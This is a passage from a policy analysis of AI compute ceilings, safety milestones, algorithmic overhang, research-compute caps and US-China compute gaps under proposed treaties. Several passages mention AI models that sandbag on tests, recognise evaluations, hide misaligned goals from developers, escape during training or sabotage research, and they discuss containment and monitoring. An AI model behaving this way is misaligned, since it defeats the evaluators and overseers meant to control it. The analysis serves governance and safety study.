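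The choice between the Conditional AI Safety Treaty and a milestone-indexed ceiling depends on what should happen when the evidence is unclear. The treaty lets training continue until somebody shows a danger, while the ceiling holds back larger runs until somebody shows that they are safe. Unclear evidence is likely to be common, because researchers do not yet know how to make tests that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. Scholefield and colleagues quote the UK's AI institute as saying that evaluations can't currently certify a system as safe.

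Tests can't easily justify a pause either. Scholefield and colleagues cite Righetti's argument that a model that can't do a dangerous task in a test probably doesn't pose that risk, but a model that can do it isn't necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions well, for example, without being able to help an amateur build a weapon. Righetti therefore wants tests whose results would convince policymakers outright, such as a randomised trial with non-experts. Miotti and Wasil would rather require developers to provide affirmative evidence of safety.

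Righetti also assumes that the model tries to perform well when tested. A model that deliberately underperformed would look safe, and an audit would finish too late to catch one that escaped during training. A pause power alone is therefore weak protection against the most capable models. But it is much less burdensome if models turn out to be harmless, and governments that doubt the risk would find it easier to accept.

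The two approaches can work together. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) calls for developers to present an affirmative safety case before each new stage, and for development to halt within a stage if it crosses a risk threshold. Technical staff and leadership could each call an emergency pause. In a treaty, meeting a milestone would raise the ceiling to its next level, while auditors could still stop an individual run below the ceiling.

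### What opens each stage of Plan A

The AI Futures Project, the group that analysed Pachocki's proposal, published its own plan, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in July 2026. The project describes the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its year-by-year story, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread AI development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

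| Period in the story | Strongest models allowed | What opens the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| About six months of 2029 | No new ones | Working inspections and an agreement on how to resume |
| Early 2030s | Up to a shared ceiling that keeps rising | The two governments agree on each rise |
| Mid-2030s to about 2040 | Equal to top human experts | Near certainty that the AIs are aligned |
| After about 2040 | Superintelligence | An alignment method that works at that level |

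The first gate is mostly about verification. The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the plan's text, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the project expects inspectors to locate 98.5% of existing AI chips. Both countries would move these chips to licensed data centres and install monitoring equipment that would take a year or two to develop.

In the early 2030s, both countries raise what Alexander calls a "moving capabilities ceiling" at the same time and the same rate. The *AI 2040 transparency plan* has them agree on a schedule of which capabilities are too dangerous and when a risk is worth taking. Companies publish nearly all of their research so that outsiders can check the safety cases for mistakes. The two governments consider these safety cases when deciding whether to raise the ceiling, but no particular safety result raises it automatically.

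In the story, for example, a Chinese company finds a promising way in 2031 for models to keep learning while in use. Chinese regulators think it is fine, but their American counterparts object that every safety case so far depends on studying a model before its release, which is little help if the model later picks up new abilities. The dispute reaches the two presidents, who shout and threaten each other. Xi eventually agrees to a ban if the United States adopts one too.

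*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical review, quotes this episode as evidence that the plan lacks any procedure for deciding what to permit. International agreements are supposed to limit raw bargaining, but under this one each side could cripple the other's computing if talks failed. One of the plan's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose, and that muddling through case by case with full information would still be a big improvement on the present. The reply is reasonable, but it implies that Plan A's ceiling rises by negotiation and that safety milestones only affect what the negotiators think.

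The ceiling stops rising in the mid-2030s because AI reaches a certain capability level, not because of a research result. The authors expect that strict security could contain AIs as good as the best human experts, even if the AIs were hostile. The data centres' outgoing connections would be so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and AIs from rival companies would monitor everything the models did. Nobody expects these measures to contain a superintelligence. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* describes the stopping point as AI that can at least automate AI research and continuing safety work, and calls the explanation for stopping there "pretty fuzzy".

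The last gates are the closest to real milestones. Humans give AIs a final say over matters such as nuclear weapons only when they are very certain that the AIs are aligned, and they need even stronger evidence before going on to superintelligence. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says the pause could continue indefinitely if nobody has solved alignment.

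By the plan's own reasoning, an indefinite pause would be hard to sustain. Alexander lists reasons to finish within a decade or two: treaties tend to collapse, a secret project using the missing 1.5% of chips could become dangerous after somewhat more than ten years, and better algorithms will eventually let small clusters train dangerous models. If alignment were still unsolved in 2045, the governments would have to either raise the ceiling without the evidence or keep it while the rest of the agreement weakened.

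Kokotajlo also doubts that human researchers alone would solve alignment in ten years. He thinks a billion trustworthy AI researchers at a hundred times human speed might do it in a few years. The ceiling therefore has to rise before researchers can meet the milestone for raising it further, and the earlier increases have to rely on containment. He puts the chance of a total catastrophe at about 15% even if the world followed Plan A.

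*Plan A by AI 2040*, a mostly favourable review of the plan, argues that the pace should change as researchers learn how hard alignment is. But the plan's limit on building chips and robots lets production quadruple every year, regardless of what safety researchers have found.

### Judging safety research

Unless a safety milestone is a purely mechanical test, someone has to judge whether the safety work is good. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, which tests whether AI models can make that judgment. The models chose the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals that experts had already judged. The best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans.

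A score of 60% means about 55 of 92 pairs correct, while guessing would get 46 on average. A model that guessed would score at least that well about 4% of the time, and this was the best score among several models, so it is weak evidence that any of them could judge the proposals better than chance. Newer models did no better. In November, Sarah Wang reran the test for *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* and found two of them near chance and one below it.

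The human figure matters more for a treaty, since people would presumably sit on the review panels. If each reviewer agrees with the right answer 77% of the time and they err independently, a majority vote of three would be right 87% of the time, and a majority vote of nine 97%. But experts from the same field rarely err independently, and choosing the better of two proposals is a different task from deciding whether a safety case is sound. *TASTE* gives reason for caution about handing the review to AI, but only weak evidence of how well a human panel would do. Researchers are building more tests of this kind, and *rTaste* (2026) cites two others from the same year, SoundnessBench and TasteVal.

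Another result from August 2026 is much more encouraging. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. They reduced ten measurable failures in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

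The two results are consistent because the agents could tell from the measurement that came with each failure whether a method had worked, while the models in *TASTE* had to judge a proposal before anyone had results. If this difference persists, companies will soon be able to meet milestones that consist of lowering a number, and safety case review will fall behind. The difference would also cause trouble for Plan A. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* points out that if safety needs conceptual work that is hard to check, and AI is comparatively bad at it, AI may already be speeding up AI research enormously by the time it can do that work.

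### Vague milestones and precise ones

A condition such as "an established consensus" is likely to cause a dispute whenever someone claims to have met it. Companies that want a higher ceiling and their opponents can each find experts who support their view of whether the methods work. In the 2031 episode from Plan A, both governments had all the technical facts and still disagreed, because they differed over how much risk to accept.

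A vague milestone does less harm if the ceiling stays put while the parties dispute whether the milestone has been met. The parties can also agree beforehand on who reviews the evidence, and can break a broad condition into questions that reviewers can answer. "Does this monitor catch sabotage by the strongest permitted model?" is easier to settle than "Is alignment solved?" But narrower questions are also easier for a developer to prepare for.

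Finke expects companies to work hard to meet whatever condition a treaty names, regardless of its purpose. If the milestone is a score on a deception test, they will train models until the score is good enough. The models may have become more honest or learned to recognise the test. Anthropic's automated researchers show how fast a well-defined score can now improve.

Finke describes an experiment by Zou and colleagues which shows that an AI system can pass a safety test without being safe. Well-paid testers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a system produce harmful output in ten test cases. Many succeeded in some cases, but none in all ten. A treaty with the milestone "no complete break in 3,000 hours" would have raised the ceiling. When the public got access, several people broke all ten cases within five days.

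Auditors can address part of this by keeping the tests secret, changing them often, and not telling the developer in advance which failures they will test for. They can also ask the developer to explain why a method works, then check predictions that follow from the explanation. A milestone could then combine a measurement with a safety case, so that a company would need both a good score and an argument that survives hostile review. Finke finds that accuracy and verifiability generally trade off against each other. A combined milestone would improve that tradeoff but not remove it, and the parties would still argue about the safety case.

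### Evidence from below the ceiling

Researchers can only test models that exist, so if the ceiling permits 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, all the evidence for raising it to 10²⁶ comes from models at or below 10²⁵. Models above that level may behave differently.

Raising a compute ceiling weakens some arguments in a safety case more than others. If a developer argues that its model is too weak to cause a catastrophe, a higher ceiling removes that premise. An argument that the model is contained holds until models can defeat their safeguards, which is why Plan A stops at the level of human experts. An argument that the model is trustworthy might still apply to a stronger one, but it is the hardest to confirm. Kokotajlo warns that a capable model that knew its goals differed from its developers' could hide this until it no longer needed to. The years-long track record that Scher and colleagues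 ask for could consist entirely of problems in models too weak to hide anything.

The usual reply is to raise the ceiling in small steps. Two 3.2-fold increases raise it about as much as one tenfold increase, and researchers can study the intermediate models before the second. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, an essay by an Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity, likewise says that each stage must last long enough to make the next one safe. Kokotajlo expects developers to halt and reassess several times on the way to superintelligence, and perhaps to restart some training runs with a different design.

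Small steps help most when problems grow gradually. If a model becomes able to deceive its examiners between two steps, its test results may look better than before. No step size removes this risk, but small steps make it more likely that this ability first appears in a model that can still be contained.

Some treaty designs let a single international project build stronger models first. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Bilge in which only a joint laboratory may train models above 10²³ FLOP, and nobody may exceed 2.5 × 10²⁵. The laboratory would gather evidence about stronger models under heavy security before any company could build them. It would face the same uncertainty about its own next model, but the work would happen at one guarded site instead of many. Finke doubts that states would readily create such a powerful body. He adds that if the treaty required a particular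 country to join before the limit could rise, that country could block the increase by staying out.

### When the evidence gets worse

Current methods for monitoring AI are weakening as models improve, so developers can meet a safety milestone and later stop meeting it. For example, a treaty might raise the ceiling because monitors could read a model's reasoning. If later models stopped writing their reasoning down, the reason for raising the ceiling would no longer apply.

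Consistency then requires the ceiling to fall, which the formula allows because m can go down as well as up. The proposals include little on lowering the ceiling. Aguirre's agency may lower the limit in response to better algorithms "etc.", and the "etc." could be read to include bad news about safety. Scholefield and colleagues propose a power to pause development in direct response to such news, but it doesn't set a lower limit.

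Restoring the old ceiling would achieve almost nothing, because algorithms would have improved in the meantime. In the earlier example, the milestone raised the ceiling from 1.1 × 10²⁴ to 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP after two years. If the monitors fail two years later, efficiency will have grown 81-fold since the treaty began, and a ceiling of 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP will permit 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, only slightly less than the 10²⁶ that the milestone allowed. To return to the original 10²⁵, the parties would have to cut the ceiling to 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP.

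Even that cut would affect only new models. Companies would still have the models they trained in the meantime, which the monitors can no longer watch. The treaty would need separate rules for those models, such as confining them to secure data centres or suspending their use in AI research.

A more serious objection is that a company will look less hard for problems if finding one lowers its ceiling. Rules based on incidents have the opposite flaw, because a government or group that wanted a lower ceiling could cause incidents on purpose. Finke raises this possibility and cites a count of 370 AI incidents in 2025, 211 of them attributed to malicious actors. The parties could partly avoid both problems by having outside auditors run tests on a fixed schedule and using incidents only as a reason to test sooner.

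They could also make every rise temporary. Every year or two, developers would have to show that the milestone still held on their newest models, and m would drop back if they failed or if the parties could not agree. A company that built data centres for the higher limit would be taking a risk, but would have a strong commercial reason to keep its monitoring working.

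## Unused algorithms and chips beneath a ceiling

When a compute ceiling comes back down, a company that built data centres for the higher ceiling still owns the chips, and its researchers still know any training methods they found in the meantime. These chips and methods are both forms of overhang. *Cruxes for overhang*, by the research group AI Impacts, defines overhang as the extent to which leading developers could quickly make their systems more capable if they wanted to and the rules allowed it, especially by scaling up training compute.

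### How overhang builds up

Suppose a treaty starts with a ceiling of 10²⁵ FLOP, which a company can reach in 90 days with about 3,300 H100s, and algorithmic efficiency grows fivefold every year. After two years, efficiency is 25 times higher, so a ceiling indexed to efficiency has fallen to 4 × 10²³ FLOP. The best model the company may train is no more capable than it was at the start, but training it in 90 days now takes about 130 chips.

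The better algorithms are one form of overhang, because the company knows them but may not use them at full scale. The other 3,170 chips are a second form. The company will probably use them to serve customers or run experiments rather than leave them idle, but they still count as overhang because it can move them back to training.

If the company then ignored the ceiling and trained on all 3,300 chips for 90 days, the new model would have 25 times the effective compute of the best permitted one, gaining two years of algorithmic progress in three months without adding chips. If the company had also tripled its stock of chips each year, the new model would have 225 times the effective compute.

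Under a fixed ceiling, the company would have used each new method at full scale as soon as it was ready, so no unused algorithms would have piled up. Indexing therefore creates the overhang in algorithms. But the overhang is a weak reason to prefer a fixed ceiling, because a fixed ceiling would have let the company make the same 25-fold gain by then without breaking any rule.

Something similar may already have happened at OpenAI on a small scale, without a treaty, if gw is right that the sudden fall in the company's pretraining loss in 2026 was mostly delayed catch-up.

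### Raising, breaking or abandoning the ceiling

If the parties raise the ceiling tenfold after a safety milestone, developers can use a factor of 10 from the 25-fold gain in their next training run, and a factor of 2.5 stays in reserve.

If one party breaks the ceiling, it gets the whole gain while its rivals still obey the limit. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* argues that a larger overhang makes enforcement harder because more countries and companies can afford to reach the forbidden level, and each of them gains more by going past it. Larsen and colleagues point out that someone could also leak or steal the unused methods, which would speed up other developers.

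If the agreement collapses, all parties can rapidly advance their AI at the same time. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, written a week after the open letter of July 2026, describes unused compute as "dry tinder" that could lead to a very fast takeoff. The project expects international agreements to leave more compute unused than domestic rules would, and says this is why its Plan A proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute.

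Scher and colleagues accept a similar risk in MIRI's draft agreement, which leaves existing chips running so that people can keep using today's models. They acknowledge that a country openly breaking the agreement might be able to build superintelligence before others could stop it. If the parties scrapped the chips and the factories that make them, rebuilding might take a decade or more.

### How large the jump would be

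The 25-fold figure assumes that algorithms improve as fast under a ceiling as they would without one. They might improve more slowly, because researchers need compute to find and test new methods. The essay on slowdowns notes that reasoning models could not have worked at the scale of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, however many experiments researchers had run. A low ceiling might therefore prevent some discoveries.

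*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute. In its model, if compute grows half as fast, so does the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. The paper describes the assumption about algorithmic progress as contestable. That assumption rules out AI continuing to accelerate through better software alone.

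Several years of weaker demand would also slow chipmakers' progress, because they improve partly by making more chips. A six-month pause would be too short for this to matter. According to the essay, AI companies are already short of compute, in which case few chips would sit unused.

However, scale could make the jump larger. According to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements in pretraining saved more compute in larger runs. If an agency tested such methods at a low ceiling, the index would barely change, and most of the gain would appear only after the parties raised the ceiling.

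### When a limit does more harm than good

Larsen and colleagues expect a cap on pretraining loss to create a significant overhang. A company that broke the cap could grow very quickly and might nearly return to the original trend. They expect somewhat less overhang than in their modelled path, which assumes a cap on general capabilities, because post-training could continue to improve under a cap on loss.

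They support such a limit anyway. They argue that even a temporary limit is harmful only if the faster progress after it ends outweighs the time gained before then. They add that this faster progress may never come, because the limit might last or the parties might lift it gradually.

To apply this test to the earlier example, suppose models become dangerous at 25 times the starting level of effective compute, efficiency grows fivefold a year, and nobody adds chips.

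| Policy | Time at the starting level | Time from there to the dangerous level | Danger arrives after | Overhang then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | None | 2 years | 2 years | None |
| Indexed ceiling for 2 years, then abandoned | 2 years | 3 months | 2 years 3 months | None |
| Indexed ceiling for 2 years, then permitted effective compute rises fivefold a year | 2 years | 2 years | 4 years | 25-fold |

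Abandoning the ceiling after two years delays the danger by only three months. Safety researchers get two years with today's models and three months with stronger ones, instead of two years with the stronger ones. This helps them only if a year of work on today's models is worth more than seven-eighths of a year on the stronger ones. If the ceiling lasts four years, that threshold falls to about 44% of a year, but developers could then jump 625-fold when it is abandoned.

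Safety work on stronger models may well be much more valuable. The essay on slowdowns calls the range just below a dangerous capability the "critical window". In that range, researchers can experiment on models that resemble the ones they worry about, and AI can do more of the safety work. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens adds no time inside it, and can shorten that time if developers are still using up the overhang when they reach the window. If the window is further off, the overhang runs out first and the pause makes little difference.

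In *Press Play To Continue*, Leicht argues against any pause. The essay followed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop the construction of data centres. Leicht thinks conditions are fairly favourable now, with little unused compute, several competing developers, and democracies in control of the chip supply chain. After a pause, development might resume without those advantages. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht says it would be a blunder to halt and then resume from a worse position.

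This objection would hold even without an overhang, because it concerns who develops AI after the pause and under what conditions. It is most convincing against a national moratorium that ends with nothing to replace it. Governments could use a pause to improve safety methods and inspections, so Leicht's argument depends on those gains being smaller than the losses. Leicht is more open to pacing, which would let governments slow AI down when their institutions can't keep up and speed it up again when they can.

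### Raising the ceiling in small steps

The ceiling in the last row of the table avoids a sudden jump but leaves a 25-fold overhang after four years. Permitted effective compute and algorithmic efficiency both grow fivefold a year in the second half, so the gap between permitted and possible effective compute stays the same.

To shrink the overhang, the parties would have to let capability rise faster than algorithms improve. If permitted effective compute grew tenfold a year and algorithmic efficiency grew fivefold, the overhang would halve every year and disappear after about 4.6 years. By then, permitted effective compute would have grown about 44,000-fold. The parties could hardly justify that much growth unless safety research had gone extremely well.

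Progress might also slow down by itself. The essay on slowdowns suggests raising a training cap slowly until it reaches the largest technically feasible run, after which removing the cap would have no effect. Nobody knows how large that run would be, and it could be far above the dangerous level.

### Restricting research into better algorithms

The parties could instead try to keep unused algorithms from accumulating. Scher and colleagues would prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify, though they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They worry about steady progress, sudden jumps, and approaches other than deep learning, which might need too little compute for any ceiling to restrict them.

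They think inspectors could enforce the ban because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute to this research. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. Inspectors would also treat any method outside the approved list as evidence that someone did forbidden research. Narrow applications such as self-driving cars would remain legal.

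Larsen and colleagues want to combine the limit on loss with a restriction on research into pretraining algorithms. Without that restriction, companies could spend the time finding better ways to train, which Lorica reports is Anthropic's objection to limits on pretraining. The restriction would be narrower and less intrusive than MIRI's, and would not cover post-training research. But companies could respond by moving their researchers into post-training.

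Neither restriction could easily replace a ceiling. Forethought treats the importance of scale-dependent algorithms as moderate evidence that limits on research will not work without limits on compute. A company can get more out of the methods it already has by training larger models.

### Capping the compute spent on research

Chip-hours are easier to count than ideas, so some proposals limit the compute that researchers may use. A ceiling on each training run barely limits research compute. The essay on slowdowns cites an estimate, based on one company in one year, that final training runs use only about a tenth of research and development compute. It recommends a hard cap on each company's total research compute, a rising tax below the cap, and a ceiling on single runs as a backstop. Companies with approved safety cases would get a larger allowance.

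Dean and Larsen would cap capabilities research at 15% of a company's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly builds better AI, by a year. They think this most likely won't be enough to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable, such as Plan A or MIRI's agreement.

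The cap slows the discovery of algorithms but creates an overhang of chips. A company that had cut research from 66% to 15% of its compute could multiply its research compute by 4.4 as soon as the cap ended. Research would speed up at once, but the company would still need time to turn experiments into better models, whereas a stock of unused algorithms would improve its next training run.

A constant cap also slows progress too early, according to the AI Futures Project. It modelled a rule that takes effect when AI has fully automated software engineering. Under the rule, companies use 70% of their compute to serve customers, 25% for safety research that they publish, and 5% for capabilities. The model adds another 5% for safety work that also improves capabilities. The rule gains most of its time at fairly low capability levels, before extra time is most valuable. The project therefore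 wants regulators to measure capabilities and adjust the shares as they go.

The benefit also depends on what companies do with the freed compute. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety from either customers or capabilities research. Only taking it from capabilities research delays new capabilities. In a case where full-speed development has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe, taking compute from customers early on lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capabilities research gives a chance within one percentage point of 51%.

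On these figures, nearly all of the benefit comes from the extra safety work rather than the delay. This result holds for Gan's baseline limit on how much service customers may lose, and the model assumes that more compute produces useful safety knowledge. Dean and Larsen's illustration gives most of the freed compute to customers, whose share rises from 19% to 51%, while the share for research outside capabilities rises from 4% to 11%. If Gan is right, safety research should get more of the freed compute.

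### Delaying the use of new models

Another way to slow research is to keep the newest models out of it. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) distinguish two ways to do this. A lag lets companies use only models of at least a certain age for AI research, while a freeze bars all models above a fixed capability level.

Short waiting periods would do little to delay superintelligence. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests Amodei's proposal in the AI Futures Project's latest takeoff model. In the model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, and the 14-day wait that Anthropic has adopted delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues during the wait with the previous model, which is only slightly weaker. Amodei had hoped pacing would gain an extra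 year or two.

The AI Futures Project suggested a lag of about nine months. Between Gould and Bostock's two results, each additional day of waiting adds about two days of delay. If that rate held, a nine-month wait would delay superintelligence by about a year and a half, but this is weak evidence because it extrapolates from two much shorter waits.

In the AI Futures Project's model, progress under the nine-month lag is faster at low capability levels and slower at high ones than under the minimums of 70% for customers and 25% for safety. The project thinks time matters more at high capability levels. The lag also postpones when an AI model could sabotage research or train its successor to share its goals. It would slow research little if AI never speeds research up much, so people who doubt that AI will do so might accept the lag. Auditors would have to decide which uses of a model count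 as AI research, a problem similar to defining capabilities research for a cap.

A lag creates a third kind of overhang, made up of finished models not yet in use. A company that abandoned the rule could start using its newest model that day, without training anything. A 60-day wait limits this backlog to 60 days of progress, but under a freeze it keeps growing.

elifland and romeo consider caps on research compute about as good as lags and freezes, or slightly better. They would prefer to combine a cap with a lag or freeze, because a cap slows research immediately and a lag or freeze does more in the long run. They think the difference between the options is small enough that advocates should push for whichever is clearly more feasible.

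### Research limits and the need for an index

Effective limits on research would weaken the case for an efficiency-indexed ceiling, because algorithms would improve slowly and the ceiling would hardly have to move. At g = 1.1, it would fall by only 38% in five years, and a review every few years could handle that without a formula.

If the limits fail, the index will probably fail too. An agency can only measure methods it knows about, and a ban gives researchers a reason to hide new ones. Suppose known methods improve by a factor of 1.2 a year and a secret laboratory's methods improve by a factor of 3. After three years, a training run at the legal ceiling would give the laboratory about 16 times the effective compute that the parties intended.

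An index can lag behind even legal progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found an acceleration in OpenAI's pretraining loss that began in February 2026, but OpenAI did not publish the data until November, so a yearly review in the autumn would have missed it.

Indexing is most useful between these extremes, when research limits slow progress without stopping it and most of the new methods are public. If g falls to 1.5, a fixed ceiling would still permit 7.6 times the original effective compute after five years. An index could also help inspectors enforce the research limits. If the efficiency of newly trained models rose faster than the approved methods could explain, somebody would probably be using a forbidden one.

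## What a moving ceiling does to a trailing power

A compute ceiling that is equal on paper removes only part of a leader's advantage, and how much it removes changes when the ceiling moves. Invented numbers make this easier to follow. Suppose the leader can put 9 units of compute into one training run and the trailing power can put in 1. The leader's algorithms are also twice as efficient, so the two efficiencies are 2 and 1. Each side's largest run then has an effective compute of

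(compute available or the ceiling, whichever is smaller) × algorithmic efficiency

The gap in the table is the leader's effective compute divided by the trailing power's. Capability rises roughly with the logarithm of effective compute, so this ratio is more informative than the difference.

| Situation | Leader | Trailing power | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ceiling | 9 × 2 = 18 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 18 |
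| Ceiling of 3, at first | 3 × 2 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 |
| Ceiling of 3, after the trailing power builds up | 3 × 2 = 6 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 2 |
| Ceiling falls to 1, both sides' algorithms triple | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 3 = 3 | 2 |
| Ceiling falls to 1, only the leader's algorithms triple | 1 × 6 = 6 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 6 |
| Ceiling rises to 9, at first | 9 × 2 = 18 | 3 × 1 = 3 | 6 |
| Ceiling rises to 9, after the trailing power builds up again | 9 × 2 = 18 | 9 × 1 = 9 | 2 |

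### Fixed, falling and rising ceilings

A fixed ceiling of 3 cuts the gap from 18 to 6 on the first day, because only the leader has to shrink its largest run. The trailing power can then triple its largest run, which cuts the gap to 2. More chips can't reduce it further, since the rest of the gap comes from the algorithms.

Now suppose the ceiling falls from 3 to 1 while the leader's algorithms become three times as efficient. A trailing power that has not yet added any chips immediately matches the leader's compute. If its own algorithms have also become three times as efficient, the gap is 2, which it could have reached under the fixed ceiling only by adding chips. But it is now at the ceiling, so more chips would not allow a larger run. A trailing power that had already built up to 3 units still has a gap of 2, but needs only a third of those chips for its largest run.

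If only the leader's algorithms improve, the gap is sixfold. The leader still has an effective compute of 6, while a trailing power that had built up to 3 has to go back to 1. The leader's discovery would make the trailing power's next legal model weaker than its last one.

A fixed ceiling would not have protected the trailing power's relative position. Under a fixed ceiling, the leader's effective compute eventually exceeds the trailing power's by 18 to 9 if both make the same progress, and by 18 to 3 if only the leader does. The falling ceiling produces the same ratios of 2 and 6, but sooner and at a third of the effective compute.

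In the rising-ceiling example, the efficiencies are again 2 and 1, and the trailing power has built up to 3 units. A safety milestone then raises the ceiling to 9. The leader already owns the chips and trains its next run at the new ceiling, so the gap jumps from 2 to 6. It returns to 2 only after the trailing power has tripled its compute again.

The parties could avoid the jump by raising the ceiling no faster than the trailing power's compute grows. Its chip production would then limit the ceiling even when safety research was ready for a higher one. They could also take the milder step of announcing each rise a year or two ahead, but both sides would use the time to build chips they could not yet use for their largest runs, which would add to the overhang.

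### Whose efficiency the index follows

The ceiling in the example fell as the leader's algorithms improved. A treaty could instead tie the ceiling to the best public methods, or give each party a ceiling based on its own efficiency. Suppose only the leader improves its efficiency, from 2 to 6, and keeps its new methods secret. The parties want to hold the leader's effective compute at 6, and the trailing power starts with 1 unit.

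| Index follows | Leader's ceiling | Trailing power's ceiling | Effective compute at first | After the trailing power builds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The leader's efficiency | 1 | 1 | 6 to 1 | 6 to 1 |
| Public methods | 3 | 3 | 18 to 1 | 18 to 3 |
| Each party's own efficiency | 1 | 6 | 6 to 1 | 6 to 6 |

An index based on public methods misses the secret improvement, so the ceiling stays at 3 and the leader triples its effective compute. This index leaves the trailing power free to build, but it fails as a safety measure and opens a gap of 18. An index based on the leader's efficiency holds the leader back but keeps the gap at 6 for as long as the methods stay secret.

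Only the third index equalises capability, but it requires the treaty to allow the trailing power six times as much compute per run as the leader, which would be difficult to get through the US Senate. The limit on pretraining loss that Pachocki suggested has much the same effect, and the treaty would not need to state a different number for each power.

Separate ceilings reward each party for appearing less efficient than it is. If the leader has an efficiency of 6 and persuades the inspectors that it is 2, its ceiling is 3 instead of 1, and it can train with three times the agreed effective compute. A leader could also hide its methods under the first index, but its rival would then get the higher ceiling too.

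If both sides published their methods, the choice would hardly matter, because the leader, the trailing power and the public would all have the same algorithmic efficiency. A trailing power therefore has a reason to ask for disclosure as part of any falling ceiling, but a leader that thinks its algorithms are its main advantage has an equally good reason to refuse.

### What the nine-to-one estimate counts

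*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), written for the research group Forethought, estimates the American advantage over China in AI compute at about 9 to 1, the ratio used in the example. The estimate covers each country's total compute, including the chips that serve customers.

Other estimates are somewhat lower. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, a ratio of about 7 to 1. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gave 77% and 12%, or a little over 6 to 1.

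None of these is a ratio between training runs. Parrack uses a ratio of about 3.5 to 1 for one leading American company and a Chinese counterpart. With a ratio of 3.5 instead of 9, the gap in the example would be 7 without a ceiling, and a ceiling of 3 would reduce it only to 6. The ratio also depends on which companies one compares. According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

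If the Chinese government pooled the country's chips, it could do better than any Chinese company, which Parrack treats as an objection to his own argument. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total, which implies a total of about 2 million. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than 4 million at that date, or at most 1.3 million each on average. A pooled Chinese effort could therefore, in principle, have used more compute than the three companies' average, although the chips are of different makes, sit in different places and are needed for other work.

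### Where the proposed ceilings would bind

Most of the ceilings in the treaty drafts are far below what China can already train. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has computing capacity equal to 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. In 90 days, at 40% of rated speed, it could do a training run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The largest American site, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has about 14 times the capacity and could reach 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP in the same time. These are upper limits, since they assume that the owner uses the whole site for a single run and that Huawei's chips work together as well as Nvidia's do.

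On those figures, a ceiling below 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP immediately limits both countries to the same compute and leaves China no room to grow. The 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in Miotti's treaty and the MIRI agreement is low enough to do this, and DeepSeek exceeded it with R1. Chip supplies would have almost no effect on the largest legal run, and the gap between the countries would depend only on algorithms, as it does in the example when the ceiling falls to 1.

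A ceiling gives China room to catch up only if it falls between what the two sites can train, and Aguirre's 10²⁷ FLOP is the only draft ceiling in that range. It is about four times what Horinger can train in 90 days. Epoch AI projects that the site will grow to the equivalent of 141,000 H100s by early 2028, which works out to a factor of roughly 1.6 a year. At that rate, China would take about three years to reach the ceiling, and about two and a half more each time the ceiling tripled. These estimates are weak because they rest on a forecast for one site, and longer runs or several linked sites would shorten the wait.

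China's chip industry seems unlikely to shorten the country's lag much. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 without foreign memory. Huawei is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need beside the processor. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its entire domestic supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* assumes that China's share of the world's AI compute will rise from 11% to about 15% by 2031.

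A milestone-indexed ceiling that starts low would therefore put China at little disadvantage at first. Raising it from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would open no gap in compute, since both countries have the chips for either. The jump from 2 to 6 in the example would become a problem only when the ceiling exceeded the compute China could assemble for one training run.

### How far behind Chinese models are

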